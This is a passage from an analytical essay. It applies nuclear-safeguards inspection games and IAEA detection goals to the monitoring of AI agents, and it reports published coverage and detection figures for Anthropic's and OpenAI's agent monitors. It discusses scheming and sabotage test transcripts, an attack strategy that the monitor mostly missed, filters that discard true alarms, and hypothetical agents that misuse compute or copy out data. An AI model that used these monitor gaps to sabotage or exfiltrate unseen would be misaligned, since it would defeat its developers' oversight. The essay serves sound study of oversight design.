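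With a single visit, the penalty also determines whether the date needs to be random. If the penalty exceeds half a year's gain, an inspector can deter the violation with a fixed date near mid-year. If it is between 0.37 and 0.5 of a year's gain, only a random date that the violator cannot observe can deter the violation. If it is smaller still, one visit cannot deter it.

### Misses and false alarms

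Suppose now that an interim inspection misses a violation with probability β, while the year-end inspection remains perfect. With one visible visit at time t, a violator who starts on the first day expects a delay of (1 − β)t + β. One who waits for the inspector to leave still gets 1 − t. The two are equal when

t = (1 − β)/(2 − β)

and the delay is then 1/(2 − β). For a secret visit, the latest date becomes 1 − e^(−(1 − β)) and the expected delay e^(−(1 − β)).

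| Miss probability | Best date if visible | Delay if visible | Latest date if secret | Delay if secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An inspector with a less reliable test should visit earlier in the year. A violation that the test misses continues until the end of the year, so a higher chance of a miss makes starting early more attractive to the violator. An earlier visit offsets this by shortening the delay before detection when the test works. Keeping the visit date secret also helps less when the test is poor, and it makes almost no difference at a miss probability of 90 per cent, because the visit rarely finds anything.

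For k visible visits, the expected delay is

1/(1 + k(1 − β))

so what counts is the number of visits multiplied by the probability that each one detects a violation. Ten visits that miss half the time are as good as five perfect ones. The formula assumes that misses on different visits are independent. For several secret visits with misses, Avenhaus and Krieger offer a solution but have not fully proved it.

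An inspectorate can use this formula to choose between a few thorough visits and many quick ones. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a facility with 100 items, where a state must falsify three to obtain a significant quantity. The inspectors want an average delay of no more than 2.9 months. Even three perfect visits would not be enough, because the delay would be three months.

| Visits a year | Miss probability allowed | Items to check per visit | Items to check per year |
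|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 37% | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 48% | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 55% | 18 | 126 |

More visits reduce the total number of checks, but each visit has a fixed cost. Five visits are cheapest if that cost is between 8 and 20 times the cost of checking one item. Each of the five visits misses more than a third of violations, which would look poor in a report on a single inspection, but the plan as a whole meets its target.

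False alarms complicate the game because they harm both sides. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) included both kinds of error in the game with one visible visit, but treated it as a contest in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), whose version Avenhaus and Krieger present, gave each side its own cost for a false alarm. If α is the false alarm probability, f the cost of a false alarm to the inspected party and d its gain from a year of undetected violation, the best date for one visible visit becomes

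t = (1 − β − αf/d)/(2 − β)

In this model, false alarms can only happen before a violation has begun, so a violator who starts on the first day avoids them. That makes starting early slightly more attractive, so the inspector has to visit sooner.

False alarms usually have little effect on the best inspection date. If a false alarm harms the inspected party as much as a month of violation would benefit it, and the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss are 5 and 10 per cent, the visit moves forward by less than a day. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning dates, even though resolving them may be a lot of trouble. The exception is when false alarms are so harmful to the inspected party that a violator would start immediately just to avoid them. With two or more visits, the calculated date for an interim inspection can then fall on the first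 day of the year, which makes little practical sense, so Avenhaus and Krieger recommend making fewer visits instead.

With two visits, an inspector gets the same expected result whether it fixes both dates at the start of the year or reschedules the second after clearing up a false alarm at the first. Clearing up the alarm tells the inspector that no violation has started yet, but the violator adjusts its own plan to compensate.

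### When only the deadline matters

Minimising the average delay makes sense if each extra week of violation does about the same harm. But if a state needs a month to turn plutonium into bomb parts, detecting the diversion after two months is little better than detecting it after six. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) studies games with a critical time, within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet the aims of an agreement. The IAEA's timeliness goals are deadlines of this kind.

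In the basic version, the year consists of L periods, each as long as the critical time. The violator acts at the beginning of one of them, and only an inspection at the end of the same period is in time. There is no guaranteed year-end inspection, so a visit on the last day counts as one of the inspector's k visits. If the violator can't see the visits and there are no false alarms, both sides should treat all periods alike. The chance of detection in time is then

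(1 − β)k/L

With a deadline of one month, L is 12. To reach a 90 per cent chance of timely detection, the inspector needs eleven perfect visits a year, or all twelve if each misses 10 per cent of violations. The chance of timely detection replaces the ordinary detection probability in the deterrence condition. An inspector that eventually detects every violation may therefore deter nobody if most detections come too late.

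A violator who can see the visits does better here too. In von Stengel's game with two periods and one visit, the state expects to gain a third of the value of a successful violation if it can see the visit, and to break even if it cannot.

False alarms again favour slightly earlier inspections, since a violator who waits for the second period may face a false alarm first. In an example with the same payoffs, a false alarm is a fifth as bad for the state as being caught, and the error probabilities are 5 per cent for false alarms and 10 per cent for misses. The inspector should then choose the first date 50.1 per cent of the time.

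A plan that is best for reducing the average delay can fail completely against a deadline. Suppose the inspector has one secret, perfect visit in addition to the guaranteed year-end inspection, and must detect a violation within four months. The table shows the worst a well-informed violator can do against each of three plans.

| Date of the interim inspection | Longest expected delay | Lowest chance of detection within four months |
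|---|---|---|
| Always the end of month 6 | 6 months | 0% |
| Diamond's random date in the first 7.6 months | 4.4 months | 0% |
| The end of month 4 or month 8, with equal probability | 6 months | 50% |

Diamond's plan fails because a violator can start just after the latest possible date, 7.6 months into the year, knowing that the next visit will be at the end of the year, 4.4 months later. The third plan has no shorter an average delay than a fixed mid-year visit, but it is the best possible plan for this deadline, because a violator who chooses at random between starting on the first day and starting at the end of month 4 can always limit the inspector's chance of detecting the violation in time to 50 per cent.

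Whether a monitor should aim to minimize the average detection delay or to meet a deadline depends on how harm accumulates. An AI agent that quietly uses its company's computers for its own purposes does more damage the longer it continues, so the average delay is a reasonable measure. An agent that copies confidential data out of the company has done most of the damage once the copy is complete, so the company needs a deadline. The company could not tell from an average detection time of two hours how often its monitor meets a one-hour deadline.

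### Audits of power-grid clocks

*An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (Provan and Zhu, 2026) applies an inspection game to electricity grids. When a generator is disconnected from the grid, a controller can keep it in step with the grid so that operators can reconnect it at any moment. The controller relies on two measuring devices, one on each side of the open circuit breaker, whose clocks are set by satellite navigation signals. An attacker who broadcasts false signals can slowly make the two clocks disagree. A difference of 0.56 milliseconds can put the generator 10 degrees out of step while the controller still shows it as in step, and reconnecting it then can cause damage.

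Operators can occasionally audit the clocks against an independent source. Between audits, they can use monitors, here meaning instruments such as oscillators that keep their own time. Provan and Zhu calculate how far apart the audits can be if every attack that succeeds between two of them must leave enough evidence to be detected. The audit dates are known, and the defender chooses the precision of its instruments rather than the dates. It announces that choice, and the attacker then decides how to move the clocks so that they reach the dangerous disagreement just before the next audit.

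The attacker tries to leave as little evidence as possible. Provan and Zhu measure evidence by how much the instrument readings differ statistically from those of a normal period. Their central result is that this difference equals how unusual the most plausible innocent explanation would be. That explanation is the least unusual combination of ordinary disturbances that would produce the same readings. A drifting clock looks like a small change in the grid's frequency if it is on one side of the breaker, and like a change in the generator's load if it is on the other. A good monitor makes such explanations less believable. The same reasoning applies to material accountancy, where measurement error is the innocent explanation for missing plutonium.

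The study uses a false alarm probability of 0.1 per cent and a target detection probability of 50 per cent. Under its assumptions, detecting 90 per cent of attacks at the same false alarm probability would require twice as much evidence. A stricter version that allows an average of at most about one false alarm a day requires about three times as much.

If an attacker can move the clocks no faster than the assumed limit, an attack takes at least 14 seconds to become dangerous, so auditing more often than every 14 seconds would be safe without monitors. Monitors allow longer intervals, and combining all their readings allows intervals between 1.1 and 8.4 times as long as checking each monitor separately. In the case study, the better oscillator belongs on the grid's side of the breaker, not the generator's.

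These intervals are close to the longest that any detector could support. With longer ones, there would be some attack against which no test could meet the 50 per cent target. The intervals do not guarantee that a practical detector will meet it, because the calculation assumes the defender has a test designed for the particular attack. Provan and Zhu leave the design of a single test for attacks of unknown form to future work.

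## How the targets fared in practice, 1983 to 2026

A detection probability calculated in advance assumes that inspectors make their planned visits and measurements, which they often did not do in the early 1980s. Peter Tempus reported in *Progress in safeguards* (1984) that the IAEA had fully attained its inspection goals at 17 per cent of the facilities it inspected in 1978 and 46 per cent in 1983. For the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at these facilities, the share rose from 48 to 64 per cent.

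An inspection goal has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For the quantity component, inspectors have to check enough material over a year to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity. For the timeliness component, they have to make interim checks often enough to rule out an abrupt diversion. Tempus, who then headed the IAEA's safeguards department, blamed most of the failures on faulty surveillance equipment, too few inspectors and slow negotiations with governments over new instruments.

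He argued that partly attained goals still had value. A missed deadline during the year did not invalidate the year-end conclusion, a detection probability well below 90 per cent might still deter a state, and a state could not predict where inspectors would fall short. The last argument works only if the shortfalls are random. A government that is delaying approval of a new camera knows which of its plants lacks one.

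Attainment later improved, at least as reported. Heinonen, who had once held the same post as Tempus, compared the IAEA's annual implementation reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017).

| Year | Facilities counted | Goals fully attained |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Those with more than one significant quantity, except enrichment plants | 17% |
| 1983 | The same | 46% |
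| 2000 | Those with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including irradiated fuel | 88% for quantity, 85% for timeliness |
| 2010 | Those in countries under "integrated safeguards", a lighter regime described below | 74% to 95%, depending on the type of facility |
| 2015 | All | No figures |

The figures for 1983 and 2000 are not strictly comparable, because the IAEA introduced uniform criteria in 1991. From then on, attaining a goal meant completing the activities the criteria listed for that kind of facility. Inspectors could also claim partial attainment of the timeliness component if they did the required checks in more than 70 per cent of the intervals.

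Other accounts are less favourable. GAO, the US government's auditor, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) that budget limits were preventing the IAEA from meeting its inspection goals. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, wrote that the agency "rarely met" its timeliness goals. Roberts gives no percentage, so the IAEA's own figures are better evidence for 2000. He also notes that the material under safeguards, measured in significant quantities, grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed roughly constant.

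It is hard to tell how well the IAEA met its targets after 2000 because it reported less about them. By 2010 it no longer reported separately on quantity and timeliness, or on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. By 2015 it reported no attainment figures, although it had added more about spending. According to Heinonen, its internal guidelines still required minimum quantity and timeliness goals.

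### Plants too large for the quantity goal

At large plants that process plutonium in bulk, inspectors could complete every listed activity and still have little chance of noticing the loss of one significant quantity, because the measurement error in the material balance is too large. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA responded with a relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", which depends on what instruments can detect. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the smallest loss that accounting could detect with 95 per cent probability would be 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

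The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had reached a similar conclusion in 1995. It doubted that the IAEA's conventional accounting could reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year at any plant handling much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel. No plant that large was then under full IAEA safeguards, but Japan was building one at Rokkasho. Unless other methods could make up for this weakness, OTA wrote, the IAEA would have to conclude that it could not safeguard Rokkasho to the standard it applied at smaller plants. Kuperman and colleagues report that after 15 years of work on Rokkasho's safeguards, the IAEA still could not meet its detection goals there.

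OTA did not think this made safeguards useless. The measurement error is as likely to make a loss look bigger as to hide it, and a state cannot know in advance which will happen. If the error is 80 kilograms, a state that takes 80 might produce a gap of zero or 160. The state therefore cannot count on taking that amount unnoticed, as critics tended to assume it could. OTA added that if there is even a 10 per cent chance of detection, a state cannot be more than 90 per cent confident of success.

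This argument is good for large diversions but weak for small ones, because with an error of that size, taking 8 kilograms, a single bomb's worth, barely raises the chance of an alarm. Any deterrent against taking that amount has to come from cameras, seals and the presence of inspectors. OTA thought these made an important contribution that was very difficult to quantify.

Real losses give some idea of how the accounts perform. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The pipe had leaked for about eight months before the plant's accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, and finding it took another month. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, also missed the leak, although they had access to the accounts and were working to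 the same one-month goal as the IAEA.

Nobody was trying to hide the THORP leak, so in one way it should have been easier to detect than a diversion. In another way it was harder, because the plutonium never left the building, whereas a state diverting it would have had to get it past the cameras and seals. The operator said afterwards that its accounting system was not designed to track material in real time, though in 2001 it had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP.

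By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, could not account for 69 kilograms of plutonium. Most of it was probably dust stuck to equipment inside the sealed boxes where the work took place. The instrument for measuring this dust was so imprecise that the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if all 69 kilograms were in the boxes. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

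The plutonium gap at Tokai's reprocessing plant was about 206 kilograms after 25 years of operation. Japan announced that figure in January 2003 and within months revised it to 59 kilograms, attributing the rest to liquid waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues ask how anyone could have calculated these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

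None of these cases is known to have involved a diversion, but they show how long an alarm can stay unresolved. A one-month detection goal means little if inspectors notice a gap within the month but then need more than two years to find out whether anything is missing.

### Cochran's case against the numbers

Cochran argued in 2005 that the goals themselves were wrong, and that even the plants that could meet them were not necessarily safe. He repeated an earlier proposal to divide the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, citing estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of how much material a bomb requires.

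| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, high skill | Highly enriched uranium, low skill | Highly enriched uranium, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |
| *IAEA significant quantity* | *8 kg* | *8 kg* | *25 kg* | *25 kg* |

The factor of eight comes from comparing the IAEA's figures with what experts would need for a small bomb. The IAEA's plutonium figure is only a third too high for a beginner who wants a bomb about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The IAEA had such a beginner in mind, so its figures are less absurd than the factor suggests. But a beginner might settle for one kiloton, which would still be a terrible weapon and, on these estimates, takes 3 kilograms of plutonium.

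Cochran also thought several of the conversion times were too long. The IAEA allowed one to three weeks for turning plutonium oxide into bomb parts. He argued that a small shielded workshop could make enough metal for several bombs in a few days, which would make the total time for oxide nearly as short as the time for plutonium that was already metal.

The IAEA's one-year goal for low enriched uranium did not reflect how much depends on the starting material and the equipment. Cochran calculates that a state starting from natural uranium needs about 2,700 early-model centrifuges to make one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in a year, but about 450 if it starts with reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent and is willing to waste some of it. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to four months at its main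 enrichment plant. By then, inspectors in Iran were visiting about every two weeks rather than relying on the one-year goal.

Cochran's most damaging objection was that a tighter deadline would not help. A month is already too late for a state that can finish its bomb parts in days, and it is still too short for diplomacy. He doubted that it would give the IAEA's staff time to report to its Board of Governors and the board time to report to the Security Council, let alone give governments time to apply pressure. He concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to operate enrichment or larger reprocessing plants.

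The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American research group that commissioned some of Cochran's estimates, still holds this view. In slides for a course, NPEC (2025) lists timely detection as "not possible" for plutonium and highly enriched uranium metal and for fresh fuel containing plutonium. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent could do irreversible damage faster than anyone could respond, it would be better to withhold the access that makes the damage possible than to set the monitor a shorter deadline.

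### The defence of the numbers

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defends the numbers mainly on practical grounds. Moore argues that a significant quantity is a planning value that determines how often inspectors have to visit, not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often by Moore's estimate, and its members already underfund it.

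The sampling formula from the 1970s gives a similar answer for the work done on each visit. At a store with 400 containers, each holding 0.4 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors have to test about 44 containers for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. They would have to test about 82 to detect the loss of 4 kilograms, and about 214 for 1 kilogram, which is roughly Cochran's figure. The extra work would be expensive but possible at a store, but it would achieve very little at a large reprocessing plant, because more visits do not reduce the measurement error.

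Moore's argument explains why the IAEA keeps the numbers, but it does not show that they are right. He concedes that if a state could make a weapon from less than a significant quantity, there is "an arguable 'hole' in the system", which the IAEA should acknowledge and keep under review. He refers readers to an article in *The Nonproliferation Review* in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko ask whether it is time for a closer look at the values. The IAEA has not changed them, and its 2022 glossary gives the same figures as in 1980.

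### From three weeks to a month

The deadlines have been less stable. In 1983 the IAEA's inspection goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium was two to three weeks, which it called the upper end of the range SAGSI had recommended. Its later glossary gives one month. The reason for the change is unclear. Larrimore, who helped write the uniform criteria, even says that all the timeliness goals of the 1970s except the one for spent fuel lasted 40 years.

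Both versions may be true if a month was always the general guideline and two to three weeks was a stricter aim for particular plants. A month would have suited a single worldwide set of criteria, since monthly visits are easier to organise than visits every two or three weeks. These explanations are guesswork, but a goal already longer than the shortest conversion time did become longer still, apparently without a public explanation.

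### What Iraq showed

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear research centre. The attack damaged confidence in safeguards, and the IAEA defended its record in its 1983 booklet. It said Iraq was abiding by its safeguards obligations and that the inspections planned for the centre's main reactor would have been "more than adequate" to detect a diversion.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme in places where the IAEA had not been looking, some of them close to the sites it had been visiting. There had also been some violations at the declared sites, but OTA reports that these involved much less than a significant quantity.

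Inspectors had generally assumed that a country had declared all its nuclear material. When a country joined the system, it gave the IAEA an initial report of this material. The IAEA later said its staff checked that the report was correct and then began accounting for material at each location, on the "tacit assumption" that the report was complete. The IAEA could legally request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but OTA says it hardly used this power before 1991, mainly because member governments would not have supported it.

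High detection probabilities at declared sites therefore gave little protection against a state that could choose where to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared plant and a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret one. A state able to build the secret plant will do so, and its risk of detection is then 10 per cent, not an average of the two figures. Raising the 95 per cent to 99 would increase the inspectors' workload without changing that risk. For a company that monitors AI agents, the equivalent of the secret plant is any system where agents can act without leaving a record for the monitor.

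Roberts found the same pattern beyond Iraq. In what he considers the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals while the activity went on. It detected the violation only in North Korea, where its measurements did not match the government's account of how much plutonium the country had produced. The IAEA then asked for a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

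OTA concluded that looking for undeclared facilities probably mattered more than small improvements at declared ones. It also warned against neglecting declared facilities, because states would start diverting material from them again if that became easy. The accounting goals had helped make secret plants necessary, and those are expensive and slow to build.

### The Additional Protocol and longer deadlines

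The IAEA's members responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Countries that do so must report more about their nuclear activities, including research and plans, and give inspectors access to more places. Since about 1995 the IAEA has also used environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and laboratories analyse the dust for traces of nuclear material. Cochran, otherwise a severe critic, quotes a judgement that sampling dramatically improved the chances of detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium at a declared enrichment plant.

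The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), 131 countries had a protocol in force alongside a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For 69 of them, the IAEA drew what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating the other 62. Another 44 countries had comprehensive agreements but no protocol, and for these it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

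Unlike the accounting goals, the broader conclusion is not quantified. Inspectors can calculate the chance of missing four empty containers among 400 because they know how many containers there are, but they have no list of the places where a government might hide a centrifuge plant, so they can't calculate the chance of missing one. The conclusion is also not permanent. In 2019 the IAEA was unable to draw it for a country that had received it before.

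Countries that receive the broader conclusion qualify for integrated safeguards, under which the IAEA reduces inspections at their declared sites. The main change was to extend the detection deadline for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year. According to NPEC's slides, routine inspections of an ordinary power reactor fell from four a year to one. The IAEA justified the change by assuming that it would probably notice a country preparing to extract plutonium from the fuel.

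The extra nine months depend entirely on that assumption. If inspectors overlook a reprocessing plant, a state that removes fuel just after a yearly inspection could have bomb parts within three months, long before the next inspection. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which estimated that a crude plant could be running four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week later.

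Kuperman and colleagues add that a state might send the fuel to a second country for processing, in which case searching the first would find nothing. They welcome the search for secret plants and the less predictable inspections that came with it, but not as a substitute for accounting. The IAEA also wanted to save money and give countries a reason to sign the protocol. This bargain has some merit because inspectors have a better chance of finding a secret plant in countries that sign, but its value depends on how likely they are to find one, which nobody has measured.

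### Criteria or judgement

Integrated safeguards still relied on standard rules. The State-level concept, which the IAEA developed over the following years, relies more on analysis of each country. Analysts work out the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb, set technical objectives for each route, and plan inspections to meet those objectives. By the end of 2019 the IAEA had State-level approaches for countries holding 97 per cent of the material under comprehensive safeguards.

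There was a good case for moving away from uniform criteria. OTA had pointed out in 1995 that much of the safeguards budget went on Japan, Germany and Canada because they had the most nuclear material, although few people suspected them of wanting a bomb. Critics also found the criteria too prescriptive. Larrimore defends the criteria, but accepts that they suited countries that meant to keep their promises and were not enough for countries such as Iraq or North Korea.

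The objection is that judgement is harder to check and easier to suspect of bias. A government that gets more inspections than its neighbour will want to know why. Roberts adds that a country's reports may be incomplete because its officials are inexperienced, while a rich country with a practised bureaucracy can produce tidy paperwork whatever it is doing. In a supplementary document, the IAEA (2014) answered governments' concerns by saying that the concept would bring no new rights or obligations and that accounting for nuclear material would remain central. In its report for 2019, the agency added that its staff reach their conclusions through uniform internal processes.

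However, a uniform process does not guarantee a uniform standard. Larrimore asked what would replace the old technical objective when inspectors were looking for undeclared activities, how often they should look, and on what legal basis the IAEA could set itself a deadline for finding activities that might not exist. He proposed aiming for "early warning" that a country was developing a weapons capability, while keeping explicit deadlines for detecting the diversion of plutonium and uranium.

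The change would be easier to accept if outsiders could see the results, but the IAEA stopped publishing attainment figures in the same years that it gave its own judgement more weight. Heinonen attributes part of this loss of reporting to the move away from the criteria, and argues that the agency could publish more without revealing confidential information. The annual report gives the IAEA's conclusions and the number of inspections it carried out, but not how far those inspections met the goals behind the conclusions.

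### Why provisional numbers lasted

In 1983 the IAEA said it would use its detection goals provisionally, until it had developed better ones. More than 40 years later, the significant quantities are the same. The IAEA relaxed other standards, either because plants could not meet them or because it thought it had found another way to detect cheating. The detection deadline for separated plutonium went from weeks to a month, the one for spent fuel went from three months to a year, and the largest plants got an accounting goal of many significant quantities. The IAEA did not tighten any of these figures, and stricter measures such as the Additional Protocol gave it new powers instead.

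Most of the people who could have changed the numbers had reasons not to. Governments pay for inspections, and from 1985 they held the IAEA's budget to zero real growth. According to Larrimore, countries with large nuclear industries already felt over-inspected. Plant operators lose production whenever they stop for a stocktaking. The IAEA would have had to admit that some plants it was safeguarding were even further from the goal than they appeared. In 2009 Larrimore, by then a consultant, suggested modest changes to the technical parameters, including the deadline for low enriched uranium. He has since written that these changes "could still be taken up".

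The critics have an interest too. Cochran wrote his 2005 paper for an NPEC conference, and NPEC commissioned Roberts's study and helped pay for the work of Kuperman and colleagues. Cochran and Kuperman's group both want to restrict plants that handle plutonium, and a smaller significant quantity makes those plants look harder to safeguard. That doesn't make their calculations wrong, and the IAEA's former project leader for Rokkasho acknowledged that its measurements could not come close to detecting one significant quantity.

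Keeping the numbers fixed protected the IAEA from the accusation that it had invented a standard for the case at hand. The one-month goal of which it reminded Iran in July 2025 had long applied to everyone. But a fixed figure can also stay in use after the assumptions behind it no longer hold. In 1983 the IAEA gave no date for reviewing its goals and did not say what evidence would lead it to change them. An AI developer could specify both when it adopts provisional targets, before anyone's budget depends on what it decides.

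## What AI developers measured and reported, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how they monitor their own agents. GovAI knew of no other company that had done so, and concluded that outsiders could not judge from these figures how effective the monitoring was. It recommended that companies report the share of agent output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asked companies to make their test attacks realistic, since results from unrealistic ones mean little.

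GovAI wants to know three things, which in nuclear safeguards terms are coverage, detection probability and detection time. Its list does not include a false alarm rate, but Anthropic has published a similar figure.

### How much the monitors see

OpenAI reported in 2026 that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic went unmonitored as of March that year, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from unusual or local set-ups.

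That is very high coverage, but of only one kind of agent. Charnock and colleagues write that developers do not disclose what fraction of all their internal agent activity they monitor. They call work on production systems, sensitive data and the files that make up a model especially consequential. If the unmonitored 0.1 per cent included much of that work, the overall figure would be misleading.

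Anthropic started the year with much lower coverage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, recommended in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic raise the monitored share of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10 per cent to nearly 100.

By April, Anthropic was running two monitors on the work of most internal users. One reads only the agent's output, including its written reasoning, and the other also reads the instructions and data the agent received. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives their sampling rates.

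| Traffic | Monitor that reads output only | Monitor that reads input and output |
|---|---|---|
| From the most common agent software | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of steps in which the agent takes an action |
| Other traffic in which the model uses tools | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. Its 25 per cent sample covers more than a quarter of an agent's actions, because a session usually has many steps and the input at each step includes what came before. If the sampling is independent, a session with ten actions has about a 94 per cent chance of being checked at least once, although a check that comes before the harmful action won't reveal it. At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent.

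These rates cannot be combined into a single coverage figure without knowing how much traffic there is of each kind. Anthropic says the arrangement covers the majority of its agents' work. It also disclosed that the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and error, or most evaluations, the tests models undergo before release. The company kept records of the training runs and most of the evaluations that staff could search later if they had a reason to.

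### How often they flag test attacks

Anthropic's April update also compares two versions of the monitor that reads both input and output. The later version writes out its own reasoning before reaching a verdict.

| Material | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks by Anthropic staff in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
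| Attack strategies from a METR tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Successful hidden tasks in a test on Linux systems (69 cases) | 70% | 93% |
| Internal transcripts selected for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The last row is close to a false alarm rate, assuming nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. The later version catches more attacks of most kinds but raises about three times as many alarms.

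The seven internal transcripts are the closest thing in the table to a test on real behaviour, and the later monitor missed two of them. Seven cases are too few to show much, since a monitor that catches 90 per cent of such behaviour would still miss two or more of seven about 15 per cent of the time. Collecting more such transcripts would help a company learn how its monitor performs outside constructed tests.

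The row for METR's tester counts strategies rather than transcripts, so it doesn't show how widely detection varied between strategies. The later version of the monitor was effective against most of them, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. A nuclear inspectorate would judge the monitor by that result, because it plans for the scheme it is least likely to discover. Anthropic instead judged that its model would be unlikely to find and use the best strategy without help. The detection probability is therefore either high or close to zero, depending on whether the agent would use that strategy, which the monitoring tests cannot determine.

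The monitor that reads only output flagged 96 per cent of conversations from a sabotage test, even though Anthropic had selected them for stealth. It flagged 72 per cent of constructed single outputs and 1.2 per cent of ordinary traffic. The 96 and 72 per cent rates are not directly comparable because they come from different material, and a whole conversation gives a monitor more chances to flag something than a single output does.

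Anthropic makes a similar argument about repeated attacks. It expects that a model willing to attack at all would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors several opportunities. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p equals 1/n, and for large n that maximum is about 37 per cent. Anthropic concludes that even in this least favourable case, the model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice.

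The calculation is right, but it does not quite support the expectation. In the same case, the model has a 37 per cent chance of never attacking and only a 26 per cent chance of attacking twice or more. Among models that attack at all, about 58 per cent do so just once. The argument limits how likely a single attack is but doesn't show that a model that has attacked once will probably do it again.

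### What reaches a reviewer, and how soon

A flag from either monitor goes to a second stage, which filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest for researchers. This stage discards 95 per cent of the flags from the monitor that reads both input and output. The researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, each the record of one agent's run.

Anthropic tested this filter by adding the five attack transcripts from its internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. This is the kind of figure GovAI asks for, but with five transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many true alarms the filters lost.

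The filters screened out some real cases. On two occasions, a model inadvertently deleted large numbers of other people's computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

The next risk report, in August, included more testing of the second stage. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's detailed commentary on it, the filters reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases discarded most of the true alarms. If a monitor flags 95 per cent of attacks and the filter keeps 40 per cent of those, only 38 per cent of attacks reach a person. The first-stage results that Anthropic reports most fully can therefore be far higher than the whole system's detection probability.

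Reviewers can also dismiss true alarms. Anthropic uses a separate system to check the tasks it trains its models on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that staff sometimes dismissed that system's warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. This supports GovAI's request that companies report how many test attacks the reviewers escalate. In April, Anthropic said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations worked.

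OpenAI said in March 2026 that it sent higher-severity cases for human review within 30 minutes. That figure leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand the case and stop the agent. Anthropic's figure of 50 trajectories a week measures workload rather than speed, since researchers could read that many within an hour of each flag or a month after it.

### An incident that took seven months to find

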